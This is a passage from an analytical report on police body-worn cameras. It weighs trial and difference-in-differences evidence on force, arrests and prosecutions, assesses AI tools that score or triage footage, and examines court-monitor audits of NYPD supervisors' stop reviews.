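This result fits the earlier regrouping of the ten trials by compliance and has the same weakness, since the police forces also differ in other ways. The data include those ten trials, so the test isn't fully independent. Lum and colleagues also ran about 30 such comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. They argue that the result is more credible because discretion made no difference to complaints, arrests or assaults, outcomes they had not expected it to affect. This is a strange argument for complaints, since people should have less to complain about if compulsory recording restrains officers.

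Jefferys and colleagues found a significant effect only where officers had volunteered. Use of force and complaints, taken together, fell by 31% in those studies, compared with 8% where participation was mandatory. But the 31% comes from two camera trials, in Las Vegas and Orlando, and the difference between voluntary and mandatory participation was not significant. Officers who volunteer may well use cameras more faithfully, but a department can hardly limit oversight to those who agree to it.

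### Places that adopted cameras at different times

American police forces adopted cameras in different years, which has let researchers study outcomes too rare for single trials. They compare the change in places that have just adopted cameras with the change over the same period in places that haven't, a method called difference-in-differences. If arrests fall by 12% in a city that adopts cameras and by 5% in similar cities without them, researchers attribute the extra seven percentage points to the cameras.

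Comparing the change in arrests in cities that adopt cameras with the change in other cities removes fixed differences between them, as well as national trends that affect them all equally. It assumes that arrests in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the cameras. That assumption fails if, for example, a city buys cameras after a scandal and replaces its chief in the same month. Older versions of the method could also mislead by using cities that already had cameras as the comparison group, because the effect of those cameras might still be growing.

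Headley, Baker and Kang applied the method to 697 local police agencies from 2008 to 2019 in *Body‐worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion* (2025). Arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5% after agencies adopted cameras, while arrests of White people did not change significantly. The fall was concentrated in alcohol-related cases, where officers can often choose whether to arrest, and there was no such fall in arrests for violent and property crime. Arrests of White people for weapons offences rose by 7.7%, perhaps because footage makes these cases easier to prove, though a single result among many combinations of race and offence could also be chance.

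An earlier draft reached a different conclusion about race. *Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and racial disparities* (Headley, Baker and Kang, 2023) covered 3,360 agencies and found fewer arrests overall but no change in the Black or White share of them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If Black people make up 30% of arrests, and their arrests fall by 5.5% while others stay the same, their share drops only to 28.8%, a change that could easily go undetected in a study that measures shares.

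The draft also shows that the two groups of agencies differed considerably. About 46% of the agencies with cameras were in the South, compared with 28% of those without. The researchers adjusted for state and for the type and size of agency, but these adjustments would not account for a local scandal or a new sheriff. *Do Body-Worn Cameras Change Law Enforcement Arrest Behavior?* (Pyo, 2021) likewise found a small fall in arrest rates across 142 departments.

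In the Campbell review, arrests rose by a statistically insignificant 2.4% in randomised trials but fell by 13.5% in studies with weaker designs. Other reforms may have inflated the fall in the weaker studies, or contamination between treatment and control groups may have hidden a fall in the trials. The pooled data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Almost all the evidence on cameras and police killings comes from comparisons between places. A 2020 draft of Kim's study, which Williams and colleagues used, covered 2,380 departments and estimated a 41% fall, with an interval from 2% to 76%. It compared departments that had all chosen cameras but started using them at different times, partly because of delays between the decision and the rollout. The published version, *Facilitating police reform* (Kim, 2025), analysed 593 agencies and found the falls concentrated in regions that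 previously had more killings. This fits a weaker pattern in the Campbell review, where complaints fell by 38% in five agencies with a recent scandal or outside investigation and by 10% elsewhere. Cameras may have a larger effect where there is more misconduct to prevent.

### Footage in court

A camera can change the outcome of a case even if the officer behaves as before. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, studied this in North Carolina using court records and the dates when 48 counties adopted cameras. After adoption, the rate of prison sentences among Black residents fell by 10.5%, or about 29 fewer a year per 100,000. The rate among White residents did not change significantly.

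Fewer arrests explained only about a sixth of the fall. Arrests of Black people dropped by an estimated 7.2%, just short of statistical significance, but mostly for minor charges that almost never lead to prison. The rest of the fall came from later decisions about charges, dismissals and sentences. Prosecutors who had worked with cameras for longer considered police reports less reliable, and Harrington and Shaffer estimate that this change in beliefs explains about a quarter of the effect. Officers may also have written more accurate reports because they knew someone could check them against the video.

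In interviews, 14 prosecutors and three judges described a system in which somebody nearly always watches the footage. The defence lawyer receives it, so the prosecutor needs to know what is in it before negotiating a plea. One prosecutor described an officer who had justified a stop by citing "furtive movements", when the video showed a man just sitting there. Viewing is often the weakest step in the oversight chain, but here it is one of the strongest because an opponent has access to the same recording.

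The design is fairly convincing. Cameras arrived, on average, more than two years after a council first discussed them, mostly because of funding, and the counties had followed similar trends before then. The results also held up when the researchers excluded counties with new sheriffs or other police reforms. But the study covers only one state, and a working paper that Harrington and Shaffer cite found little effect on convictions or imprisonment among people arrested in Virginia. They suggest that the Virginia result could mask greater leniency. If cameras stop officers from making minor arrests, the remaining cases are more serious on average and should lead to prison more often.

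The wider evidence on prosecutions is inconclusive. A 2023 review by Petersen and Lu, summarised by the College of Policing, covered 12 studies from the United States, Britain and Australia and found no significant overall effect on charges, convictions or guilty pleas. Effects were larger in studies of domestic violence, but all of those used weaker designs. In most of the studies, researchers could not tell whether anyone had recorded the incident or used the footage in the case. The average effect could also be near zero because video strengthens some cases and destroys others.

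### Footage in complaints, and what fewer complaints mean

Much less research examines whether footage helps investigators decide complaints correctly. Lum and colleagues concluded that existing studies had not tested whether cameras strengthen police accountability. *The Influence of Body-Worn Camera Footage on Use-of-Force Investigations* (2025) examines whether New York's civilian board upholds more allegations when it has video. As in Phoenix, officers' choices about what to film make this comparison hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues report that researchers in Las Vegas estimated savings of $6,882 in investigation costs per complaint, but quicker investigations are not necessarily more accurate.

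The number of complaints is an ambiguous measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 incidents of misconduct a year. People complain about 8% of them and file another 20 false complaints, making 100 in total. After the police get cameras, the total falls to 83. Misconduct may have fallen by 21%, with people just as willing to report it. Or misconduct may be unchanged and false complaints may have dropped from 20 to three. Or both may be unchanged while victims report only 6.3% of incidents instead of 8%, perhaps because they fear that the video will make them look bad or that the misconduct won't look serious enough.

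The bias could also run in the opposite direction. People who once expected to lose a dispute against an officer's word may complain more when they know a recording exists, which would hide a real improvement. The share of complaints that investigators uphold is also an unreliable measure, because video changes how easily they can prove misconduct. Reviewing a random sample of encounters, including those that nobody complained about, would be a better test.

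### Whether cameras are worth the money

Williams and colleagues estimate that cameras return $4.95 in benefits for every dollar spent, ranging from $0.95 to $26.51 depending on the assumptions. Their main estimate assumes one camera for every two officers, at $3,219 per camera per year. Under these assumptions, cameras cost about $393,000 per 100,000 residents and produce $1.94 million in benefits.

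About 93% of that benefit comes from applying the 9.6% fall in force, which was not statistically significant, to both fatal and non-fatal force. The researchers value each non-fatal use of force avoided at $109,000, a figure from research on what people would pay to prevent an aggravated assault. That seems high for an average incident, since they acknowledge that many studies count handcuffing as force. The reduction in complaints, the only statistically significant effect, would by itself produce a benefit of about $133,000, or 34 cents per dollar spent.

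The researchers can reasonably argue that a city has to decide whether to use cameras, and that ignoring a probable benefit because it narrowly misses a statistical threshold is also a choice. By their valuations, cameras would pay for themselves if use of force fell by only 1.4%. But they go too far in describing their result as a 1 in 7 chance that cameras have no effect on force. That figure is the chance of seeing an estimate at least this large if cameras had no effect. Their cost-benefit calculation also leaves out any increase in assaults on officers, for which the pooled estimate is a 15.9% rise that is also not statistically significant. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, where several of the researchers work, disclosed two $5,000 travel grants for a separate project from Axon, a major camera manufacturer.

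### Applying an average to one department

An average is a sensible starting point for a department with no other information, but that department may differ from those studied. Departments that volunteer for research may be unusually keen to make cameras work. Departments also count uses of force differently. Williams and colleagues cite a comparison of 11 departments in which one tied for least severe when researchers counted only lethal force, but ranked most severe when they counted all recorded force.

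Local evidence can improve the forecast, though perhaps less than a police chief would hope. Suppose a new city runs a trial as precise as Spokane's and gets the same result, a 22% fall in use of force with an interval from −61% to +55%. Weighting this result and the Campbell forecast by their precision gives a best estimate of a 14% fall, with a range from −45% to +36%, so the department still could not rule out that its cameras had increased force.

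## Trials and accuracy tests of software that reviews footage

The studies behind those averages varied who wore a camera, but not whether anybody watched the recordings. Michael White, an Arizona State University criminologist who worked on the Spokane trial, estimates in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, prosecutors and communities often review under 5% of footage. Automated review could strengthen this part of oversight, and researchers have now run trials to test whether officers behave differently when software analyses everything they say on camera.

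Whether people could review the footage instead of software depends on how much a force records. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage in London's year-long camera trial. About seven full-time reviewers could have watched all of it. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), a study funded by the US National Institute of Justice, gives an estimate of 200,000 recordings a month for Dallas police. If those recordings average 15 minutes, as London's did, Dallas would need more than 300 full-time reviewers.

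Supervisors who can watch only a few recordings may also choose them badly. Ian Adams, a former police officer who studies policing at the University of South Carolina, told Jeff Asher in the 2026 podcast *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that a busy sergeant who has to check five recordings a week will probably skip a six-hour standoff and pick something short.

### From audio to a score

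The trials so far have tested Truleo, a product from an American company of the same name. Truleo analyzes only the audio of each recording. It transcribes the speech, separates the officer's words from everyone else's, and rates the encounter based on certain kinds of phrase, such as explanations, threats, profanity and insults. Encounters with plenty of explanation get a high professionalism rating, those with insults or threats get a low one, and those with ordinary police talk fall in between. Officers can see their ratings on a dashboard the next day, and supervisors can see which encounters the software has flagged.

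Some scoring rules are simple. For example, an officer who uses more than 25 words to explain something gets points for professionalism, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). The software also identifies officers who stay polite while being sworn at, behavior that a supervisor would otherwise rarely hear about. White describes automatic emails that praise officers for highly professional encounters.

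Errors in the early steps carry through to the score. If the software attributes a suspect's swearing to the officer, the officer gets a bad rating. A transcript also loses tone of voice. Logan Seacrest of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warns in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* that software may flag an officer's sarcastic remark to a partner as a policy violation. Software that reads only transcripts also has little information about what an officer does silently, such as searching someone's pockets or overtightening handcuffs.

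Other products analyse the video images too. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* cites the vendor Polis, whose software also analyses facial expressions and body movements.

### Aurora and Richland County

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two pre-registered randomised trials of Truleo, one in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and one in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina. Adams told Asher that the researchers randomly assigned officers to three groups. The first group carried on as usual, the second saw their own ratings, and the third heard about their ratings from a supervisor. Comparing the groups presumably required the software to rate all of them, so the trials tested the effect of feedback from the software more than the effect of being analysed by it.

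Substandard professionalism fell significantly in Aurora, which was operating under a consent decree, a binding reform agreement with outside supervision. Richland County had no outside oversight, and its deputies had significantly more encounters that were highly professional. Adams and colleagues call the findings "mixed but positive", which seems right, since the main improvement in each department was on a different measure.

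The sizes of these effects come from an executive summary that circulated in 2024, long before the journal article. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cites the summary's finding that profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers between July and December. The city let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo lapse the following March, months before these results came out. A promotional page from Stirm Group says the Richland County trial involved 180 deputies and found an 82% rise in professional behaviour, close to the figure of about 80% that Adams gave Asher.

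Both percentages are hard to interpret. An 82% rise could mean that highly professional encounters went from 5% of the total to 9%, or from 40% to 73%. It is also unclear from the Denver Post's wording whether the 57% comes from comparing officers who got feedback with those who did not, or the same officers before and after. Randomisation would support only the first comparison, because a before-and-after difference could reflect an unrelated change. In Spokane, for example, complaints fell before the city had cameras.

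Adams and colleagues point to organisational and institutional contexts to explain why the two departments improved in different ways. Officers under a consent decree may well worry more about being caught misbehaving. Aurora may also have had more bad language to eliminate, while Richland's deputies could improve mostly by explaining more. The trials covered only one department of each kind, so they cannot separate the effect of the decree from that of any other difference between a Colorado city and a South Carolina county.

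The comparison between the two kinds of feedback may be more useful. Adams told Asher that low professionalism fell more when the ratings went through a supervisor, while high professionalism rose more when officers got the ratings directly on a private dashboard. This fits the distinction between deterrence and self-awareness, since only a supervisor can punish an officer for an insult. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 73 officers in Aurora and 60 in Richland County, so the differences between them are a weak basis for a policy.

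### The Arizona trial

*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* (2026) reports a smaller trial that White and his colleague Aili Malm ran in the Arizona towns of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, whose police departments had just under 100 officers between them. Randomly chosen officers used Truleo for six months while the rest did not. In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that pooled both departments.

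The pooled results on force were sensitive to correction for multiple comparisons. The trial compared at least six outcomes, namely professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. Testing each one separately in two departments makes 12 tests. If the software had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be

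1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 tests a result would need less than a 0.42% probability of arising by chance. Such corrections reduce false alarms but also make real effects harder to detect, especially in a small trial.

This trial was very small for studying use of force. Even Spokane's camera trial, with about 50% more officers, had little chance of detecting a real effect. In a trial with so little power, only an unusually large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The Arizona study also presents Bayesian probabilities, which express how likely an outcome is to have improved, given the data and some starting assumptions. This is a reasonable way to describe a promising but uncertain result, though it does not by itself correct for having looked at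 many outcomes.

The Arizona and Richland County results do not contradict each other. Professionalism moved in the same direction in both places, and a trial with fewer than 100 officers could easily miss an effect that a larger one would detect.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the Arizona trial, discloses that it has also funded Truleo and local governments that wanted to use Truleo's tools. It also supported *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (2025), a civil liberties evaluation of the software that nevertheless called for independent testing of the claimed benefits. This funding does not mean that the trial's results are wrong, but a replication with unrelated funding would help.

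### When officers learn the scoring rules

The main objection to these trials is that the software both delivers the treatment and measures most of the outcomes. Truleo's feedback shows officers which behavior it rates as professional, and the trials then use Truleo's ratings to judge whether officers have become more professional, so officers could learn to score better without otherwise improving.

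Adams told NHPR that some officers admitted to deliberately tailoring what they said to Truleo's scoring rules. White found that officers in Arizona were "acutely aware" of what they could say to earn a praise email. A cutoff such as 25 words makes this easy, because an officer who normally explains a traffic stop in 22 words can earn the extra points by adding four more, and the driver might not notice any difference. A large rise in highly professional ratings could therefore reflect a small change in how officers talk.

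Adams's response was "So what?" If an officer stops insulting people, they are better off whatever his motives. This is a good answer for insults and threats but less convincing for explanations, because an officer may meet the software's criteria by reciting a stock paragraph at every stop without telling the driver much.

Some evidence suggests that officers' words affect how traffic stops turn out. Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist at Stanford, led a team that used AI to analyse nearly 600 traffic stops by police in Oakland, California. NHPR reports that stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons. The roughly 45 words an officer spoke in the first 27 seconds helped predict whether the driver would be handcuffed, searched or arrested. But officers may give orders when a stop already looks dangerous, so teaching them to begin with reasons might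 prevent less escalation than the pattern suggests.

Officers could also improve their ratings without treating anyone better, by leaving the camera off when they expect an argument or by being just as rough while saying less. In Aurora, recorded profanity would fall if officers recorded fewer heated encounters. Researchers can check for this by comparing activation rates between the groups and by having raters who don't know each officer's group score a random sample of recordings.

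Outcomes that the software does not produce are therefore more informative. Arnold Ventures' *Grant Recipient* lists the ones planned for Arizona, and the table sorts them by measurement source.

| Outcome | Who or what produces the measurement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' professionalism and risk | The software | Officers learn which phrases score well |
| Citizens' gratitude, risk and noncompliance | The software | It may misread tone or confuse speakers |
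| Stops, citations, searches and arrests | Officers' records | A fall could mean restraint or less work |
| Use of force | Officers' reports | Officers may report more fully when software analyses the audio |
| Complaints | The public | People's willingness to complain may change |
| Injuries | Police records | They are too rare for a small trial |

The headline results from Aurora and Richland County belong in the first row. The fall in use of force in Apache Junction deserves more weight than its shaky statistics alone would give it, because an officer cannot produce it just by reciting the right phrases. A bigger trial with use of force as its single main outcome would be more useful than another set of professionalism ratings.

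### Comparing the scores with human ratings

If officers try to score well with the software, it matters whether its ratings match what people would think of the same encounter. Mustafa and Husain note that two US departments routinely used a system that analysed body camera audio without anyone assessing its accuracy. However, researchers have tested TrustStat, the Polis product that analyses video as well as audio.

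*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* compared TrustStat with 66 people (30 community members, 13 police supervisors, and 23 academics and graduate students). They rated ten Dallas police recordings for procedural justice, meaning whether officers were neutral and respectful, let people have their say and earned their trust. The three groups' median ratings ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's median was 89.49. The differences were not statistically significant, and the study concludes that the software's ratings aligned closely with the human ratings.

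Comparing medians is a very weak test, because two sets of ratings can have the same median but rank the recordings in opposite orders. Suppose people give three encounters 95, 91 and 85, and the software gives them 85, 91 and 95. Both medians are 91, but the software has ranked the worst encounter as the best. A program that gave every recording a score of 90 would probably have passed the Dallas test too. The researchers also picked the ten recordings deliberately instead of at random, and Polis, which developed TrustStat, took part in the project.

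A study in Virginia Beach provides better evidence because it compared scores encounter by encounter. Human coders had already watched hundreds of clips for a randomised trial of de-escalation training. *Artificial intelligence in police research* ran the same footage through TrustStat, which had no information about which officers had been trained. When coders noted that an officer kept repeating commands, TrustStat tended to give lower scores for respect, with a correlation of −0.38. Its respect scores tended to rise with the coders' empathy ratings, but the correlation was only 0.22. Squaring these correlations shows that the respect scores shared about 14% of their variation with repeated commands and 5% with empathy.

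TrustStat and the coders both found that the training had improved communication, but in different ways. The coders saw officers start more personal conversations and repeat fewer commands. TrustStat showed no significant difference on either measure, but it scored trained officers higher on respect, calmness and tone. The researchers regard these results as the same conclusion in different terms. That is rather generous, since two measures could both show some improvement without detecting the same change.

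Polis also sells the training that the trial evaluated, so its software was in effect assessing its own product. When the researchers asked how TrustStat calculates its scores, Polis declined to explain, citing trade secrets. An officer contesting a low score would have even less information than the researchers did. The researchers recommend using such products only as a first pass to find patterns that deserve a closer look.

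### Recognising events in the video

Some of the most serious police conduct is physical, so researchers have also tested whether general-purpose AI models can recognise it on video. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from publicly available body camera recordings. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the benchmark contains 185 hours of footage from Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute, noting, for example, whether an officer ran, drew a weapon, handcuffed someone or gave medical help.

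The researchers tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, LLaMA-VID and Qwen2.5-VL. On one-minute clips, the best were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models, struggled to identify drawn weapons. Body camera footage is blurry and shaky, whereas most of the video used to train these models is clear and well lit.

These figures are somewhat dated because all the models named here came out in 2025 or earlier. Princeton Engineering's statement that models have not substantially improved at this task may not hold for newer ones. The researchers also did not test the specialised products that police forces buy.

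Mustafa and Husain tested three newer models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, along with their own hybrid system that uses GPT-5. Each system had to list the events in a recording, give their times, and transcribe the speech, identifying each speaker. The hybrid did best on five of six measures. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real events it found with the share of its reported events that were correct, was 63.1 out of 100. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events the hybrid reported, and the hybrid attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker.

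Mixing up speakers is a serious problem for any software that rates officers by their words, though Truleo's error rate could be higher or lower. The systems were fast, each processing a minute of footage in under 39 seconds.

The test used only 27 British recordings, totalling 118 minutes, and news outlets had published 24 of them. Published footage contains more violence and more editing cuts than footage from an ordinary shift. All the systems did worse on edited releases, and also on long or noisy recordings, which are common in real police work. The models may also have seen the videos or news coverage of them during training, which would inflate the results. Human annotators made the reference labels by correcting lists of events that other AI models had drafted, so they may have overlooked events those models missed.

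### Choosing footage and judging conduct

An error rate that would be unacceptable in a disciplinary hearing can be quite useful for deciding what to watch. The difference comes mostly from how rare serious events are. If b is the share of clips that show the event, s the share of those that the software flags, and f the share of other clips that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are correct = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

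Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows an officer drawing a weapon, and the software flags 90% of those clips and 2% of the others. Among 100,000 one-minute clips, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 1,998. A department that treated each flag as a finding would be wrong about 96% of the time. But reviewers who watched every flagged clip would find 90 of the 100 clips that show a weapon being drawn in about 35 hours, while watching all the footage would take 1,667 hours.

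Even then, ten events go unseen, and nobody knows which ones. A department can estimate how many it is missing by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged footage. Random checks such as Chicago's would therefore remain useful even if software analysed every recording.

A system developed with police in Rochester, New York, shows how large the losses from filtering can be. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which splits each recording into 30-second windows and analyses the picture and sound with Gemma 4 12B, an AI model that runs on the department's own computers. It sorts the windows into "Boring", "Could be interesting" and "Must absolutely watch", and scores each one for how unusual it is.

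In one test, two trained annotators independently labelled 500 windows without seeing the software's output. The first thought 278 were worth reviewing, and the second thought 59 were. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.17, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed about which windows were more important, since 56 of the second annotator's 59 were also on the first's list, but the first had a much lower threshold for review.

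The software was useful for ranking. Of the 25 windows with the highest scores, the first annotator considered 60% high priority, compared with 18% of all 500 windows. It performed badly as a filter. A reviewer who skipped everything labelled "Boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 windows that the first annotator wanted reviewed, including 42 of her 90 high-priority ones. By the second annotator's stricter standard, the reviewer would still have missed about 25 of 59. Keita and colleagues therefore use the categories only to decide what to look at first.

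Because the annotators disagreed, it is also hard to say what an accurate judgement would be. In an informal session, reviewers thinking about tactics saw nothing in common between two recordings, while others thinking about procedure saw two traffic stops in which the driver at first refused to get out. A single score for "worth reviewing" has to be based on somebody's idea of what matters, probably the department's if a police department buys the software.

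*What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a New York project that used software to look for possible violations of people's rights. The federal court overseeing the stop-and-frisk reforms approved the project in 2021. State law distinguishes several levels of police encounter, and an officer needs reasonable suspicion for a Level 3 stop, in which the person is not free to leave. The researchers trained models to use transcripts to tell the levels apart. If the models classify an encounter as a Level 3 stop but the officer never filed a stop report, a person can check the footage.

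The models distinguished lower-level encounters from Level 3 stops with an accuracy of about 72% to 91%, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research. That would be far too low for accusing an officer of hiding a stop, but it may be plenty for selecting footage to review. Voigt and colleagues expect that applying the models more widely would uncover large numbers of unreported stops.

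They also used transcripts to measure how the whole department conducts consent searches. Officers said the word "search" in about 46% of these encounters and "consent" in about 13%, and they asked a confirming question in about 21%. The department's guide calls for all three, but officers did all three in only 3.2% of the encounters. Speech recognition will have missed some words in noisy recordings, but transcription errors are unlikely to explain a figure that low. A search can still be voluntary without the recommended wording.

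Random mistakes matter less in statistics like these than in a rating of one officer, because they largely cancel out over many encounters, but systematic mistakes do not. Voigt and colleagues found that officers used more commands, casual language and profanity with Black and Hispanic people, and that even low-level encounters with them sounded more like stops. If speech recognition worked less well in some neighbourhoods than in others, it could create or hide part of such a difference, so people would need to check a sample of transcripts from each group against the recordings.

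## Court-ordered audits of how supervisors review stops and footage

When software flags a recording, a supervisor still has to decide whether the officer did anything wrong. New York offers unusually direct evidence of how well they do this, because a team working for a federal court re-examines some stops that supervisors have reviewed. In 2013 the court ruled that the city's police had been unconstitutionally stopping and frisking Black and Hispanic residents. According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the ruling required the department to review officers' stops to make sure they were legal. The current court monitor, Mylan Denerstein, audits those reviews.

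*Twenty-Fifth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2025) explains that the legal test gets stricter as an encounter becomes more intrusive. An officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone, or briefly detain them. A frisk, or pat-down for weapons, also requires reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous. A search, such as reaching into a pocket, generally requires more, for example probable cause or voluntary consent. A lawful stop can therefore include an unlawful frisk, so the auditors judge each stage separately.

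### How the audits work

Officers must file a report on every stop, and a supervisor, typically a sergeant or lieutenant, decides whether the stop and any frisk or search were lawful. Senior officers in each precinct or other command also inspect reports. The department's Quality Assurance Section then audits a sample of reports from all 132 commands. It audited 2,098 reports in the last quarter of 2025.

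The monitor's team mostly samples reports that this section has audited. Under the procedure described in *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026), the team randomly selects 100 reports and the matching body camera videos each month, and adds 50 reports of stops in public housing each quarter. Two members assess each encounter independently, and the deputy monitor decides when they disagree. The department can dispute the assessments before the monitor makes a final decision.

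This procedure probably favors officers. The department has little reason to dispute a finding that a stop was lawful, so its objections will mostly lower the count of unlawful stops. The audit team also accepts an officer's written account unless the video clearly contradicts it, and some accounts are suspiciously alike. On January 7, 2025, two officers on the same team reported stops 18 minutes apart, and the same supervisor reviewed both reports. Each officer described a "straight edge object", dense and at least three inches long, that weighed down the person's clothing. One man had no weapon and the other had a toy pistol.

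### Supervisors approve almost everything

In the first half of 2025, supervisors approved 99% of stops, 95% of frisks and 94% of searches, according to Denerstein's *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026). The monitor's team found 11% of the same stops, 27% of the frisks and 27% of the searches unlawful. Another table in the update gives 26% for frisks and 29% for searches. Two later reports, Denerstein's *Thirtieth Report* (2026) and *Thirty-Second Report* (2026), cover the rest of the year. The table gives the percentage of stops, frisks and searches, in that order, that each group of reviewers judged unlawful.

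| Reviewers | January–June 2025 | July–September 2025 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 1 / 5 / 6 | 1 / 4 / 7 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| Senior officers in each command | 8 / 12 / 14 | 8 / 13 / 10 | 7 / 16 / 11 |
| Quality Assurance Section | 8 / 19 / 18 | 6 / 15 / 18 | 6 / 11 / 15 |
| Court monitor | 11 / 27 / 27 | 6 / 18 / 27 | 9 / 24 / 25 |

If supervisors flagged 1% of stops and 11% were unlawful, they caught at most about one unlawful stop in 11, and fewer if some of the flagged stops were lawful. By the last quarter the maximum had risen to two in nine, but supervisors had flagged only 2% of that quarter's 405 sampled stops, or about eight, so the rise could easily be chance.

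The department's own audit section found 8% of stops unlawful in the first half of the year, as did senior officers in the commands. These findings weaken any objection that the monitor is too strict about reasonable suspicion, which is a matter of judgement. In a separate study, retired New York judges reviewed recordings from spring 2022. Denerstein reports that the judges found 46% of the stops officers had initiated themselves unconstitutional, while supervisors had objected to only 1% of stops overall.

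The monitor's judgements also correlate with the outcomes of the stops. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of stops judged lawful ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of those judged unlawful. This is some evidence that the team is detecting weak grounds for suspicion and not just bad paperwork. The evidence is imperfect because the reviewers could see how each encounter ended, and finding a gun may make the original suspicion look more reasonable.

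The reason supervisors approve so many stops is less clear. The figures do not separate supervisors who watched the video and saw nothing wrong from those who only read the report. A supervisor who reads only that an officer saw a gun-shaped bulge has little reason to object. Supervisors also work closely with the officers they review, and may have led the operation themselves. Senior officers in the commands are less involved in street operations and flagged far more stops, which suggests that distance from the operations improves review, though they may also have been more worried about the next audit.

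### The specialised units

The gap matters most in units that patrol in unmarked cars looking for guns and other crime. In 2025 the monitor's team judged 83% of these units' stops, 69% of their frisks and 62% of their searches lawful. The figures for other officers were 94%, 83% and 79%. The monitor had told the units to reach 85% on all three measures by the third quarter and 90% by the end of the year. The only target they met was 85% for stops. Denerstein then set the 90% target again, for the third quarter of 2026.

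Part of the difference comes from the kind of stops these units make. An officer responding to a 911 call has information from the caller, while the only grounds for a self-initiated stop may be what the officer noticed. Across the whole department in the first half of 2025, 79% of self-initiated stops were lawful, compared with 97% of those that followed a radio call. Over the full year, 80% of the specialised units' self-initiated stops were lawful, so they may be no worse than other officers at this kind of stop but make many more of them.

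The monitor audited 50 of the 408 stop reports that one of these units, the Community Response Team, filed in the third quarter of 2024, and found that 16% of stops, 36% of frisks and 41% of searches were unlawful. The audit covered only 37 searches, so the true rate for searches could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%. The unit has become known for the 41% figure, which ProPublica applied to stops, searches and frisks together rather than to searches alone.

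Supervisors had approved 49 of those 50 stops and every frisk and search. They were at the scene in 48% of the encounters. In the one case where a supervisor found the stop unlawful, the department took no disciplinary or corrective action.

Starting in March 2023, the department's audit section did not audit stops by the citywide part of the unit, because that part reported to a central bureau outside the normal audits. In September 2025 the department moved the rest of the unit under the same bureau. ProPublica reports that this was meant to increase oversight, but it left the stops of the whole unit, about 180 officers, unaudited until March 2026. More than 2,000 stops were not properly reviewed. A former department official had told ProPublica that in this unit "everyone is a ghost", since many of its officers were not formally assigned to it.

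The monitor warned the court that the unit's true compliance was probably lower than earlier audits had suggested, but the later evidence gives little sign of this. The 2025 sample included 100 stops that the section had never audited, yet the unit's results were close to those for 2024 or better. The lawful share fell from 88% to 87% for stops but rose from 65% to 67% for frisks and from 59% to 65% for searches. The missing audits still mattered because nobody could correct an officer over an unaudited stop.

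### Stops that officers never report

Supervisors can review a stop only if the officer reports it. Officers do not have to file a stop report for a lower-level encounter, in which the person is free to leave, so supervisors do not review a stop that an officer mislabels as one. To find unreported stops, the monitor's team watches 325 body camera videos each quarter and checks whether every stop has a report. The share of stops without a report fell from 44% in early 2024 to 18% in the last quarter of 2025. The 18% is seven stops out of 38, so the quarterly results are very noisy.

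The sample figures also do not represent the whole city, because the team takes a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, however common the category is. In October 2026 the NYPD Independent Monitor published a corrected report that reweights the results to match the citywide mix of encounters. This lowers the unreported share of stops for 2025 from 26% to 18%, or over 5,500 stops. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, gives a much higher figure of almost 10,000.

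Reweighting also removes the rise in reporting between 2024 and 2025. The share of stops with a report rose from 61% to 74% in the raw samples, but was 82% in both years after reweighting. That is still a clear improvement on 60% in 2022.

None of this includes stops that officers did not film. The monitor's team found that officers had recorded 96% of reported stops from start to finish in every quarter of 2025, up from 82% in early 2024. But that figure omits stops that officers neither filmed nor reported. The audit that found a 28% recording rate in one Philadelphia district started with incidents that required recording. The different starting points could explain much of the gap between the two cities, though New York's officers may well be more diligent.

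### What happened to officers and commanders

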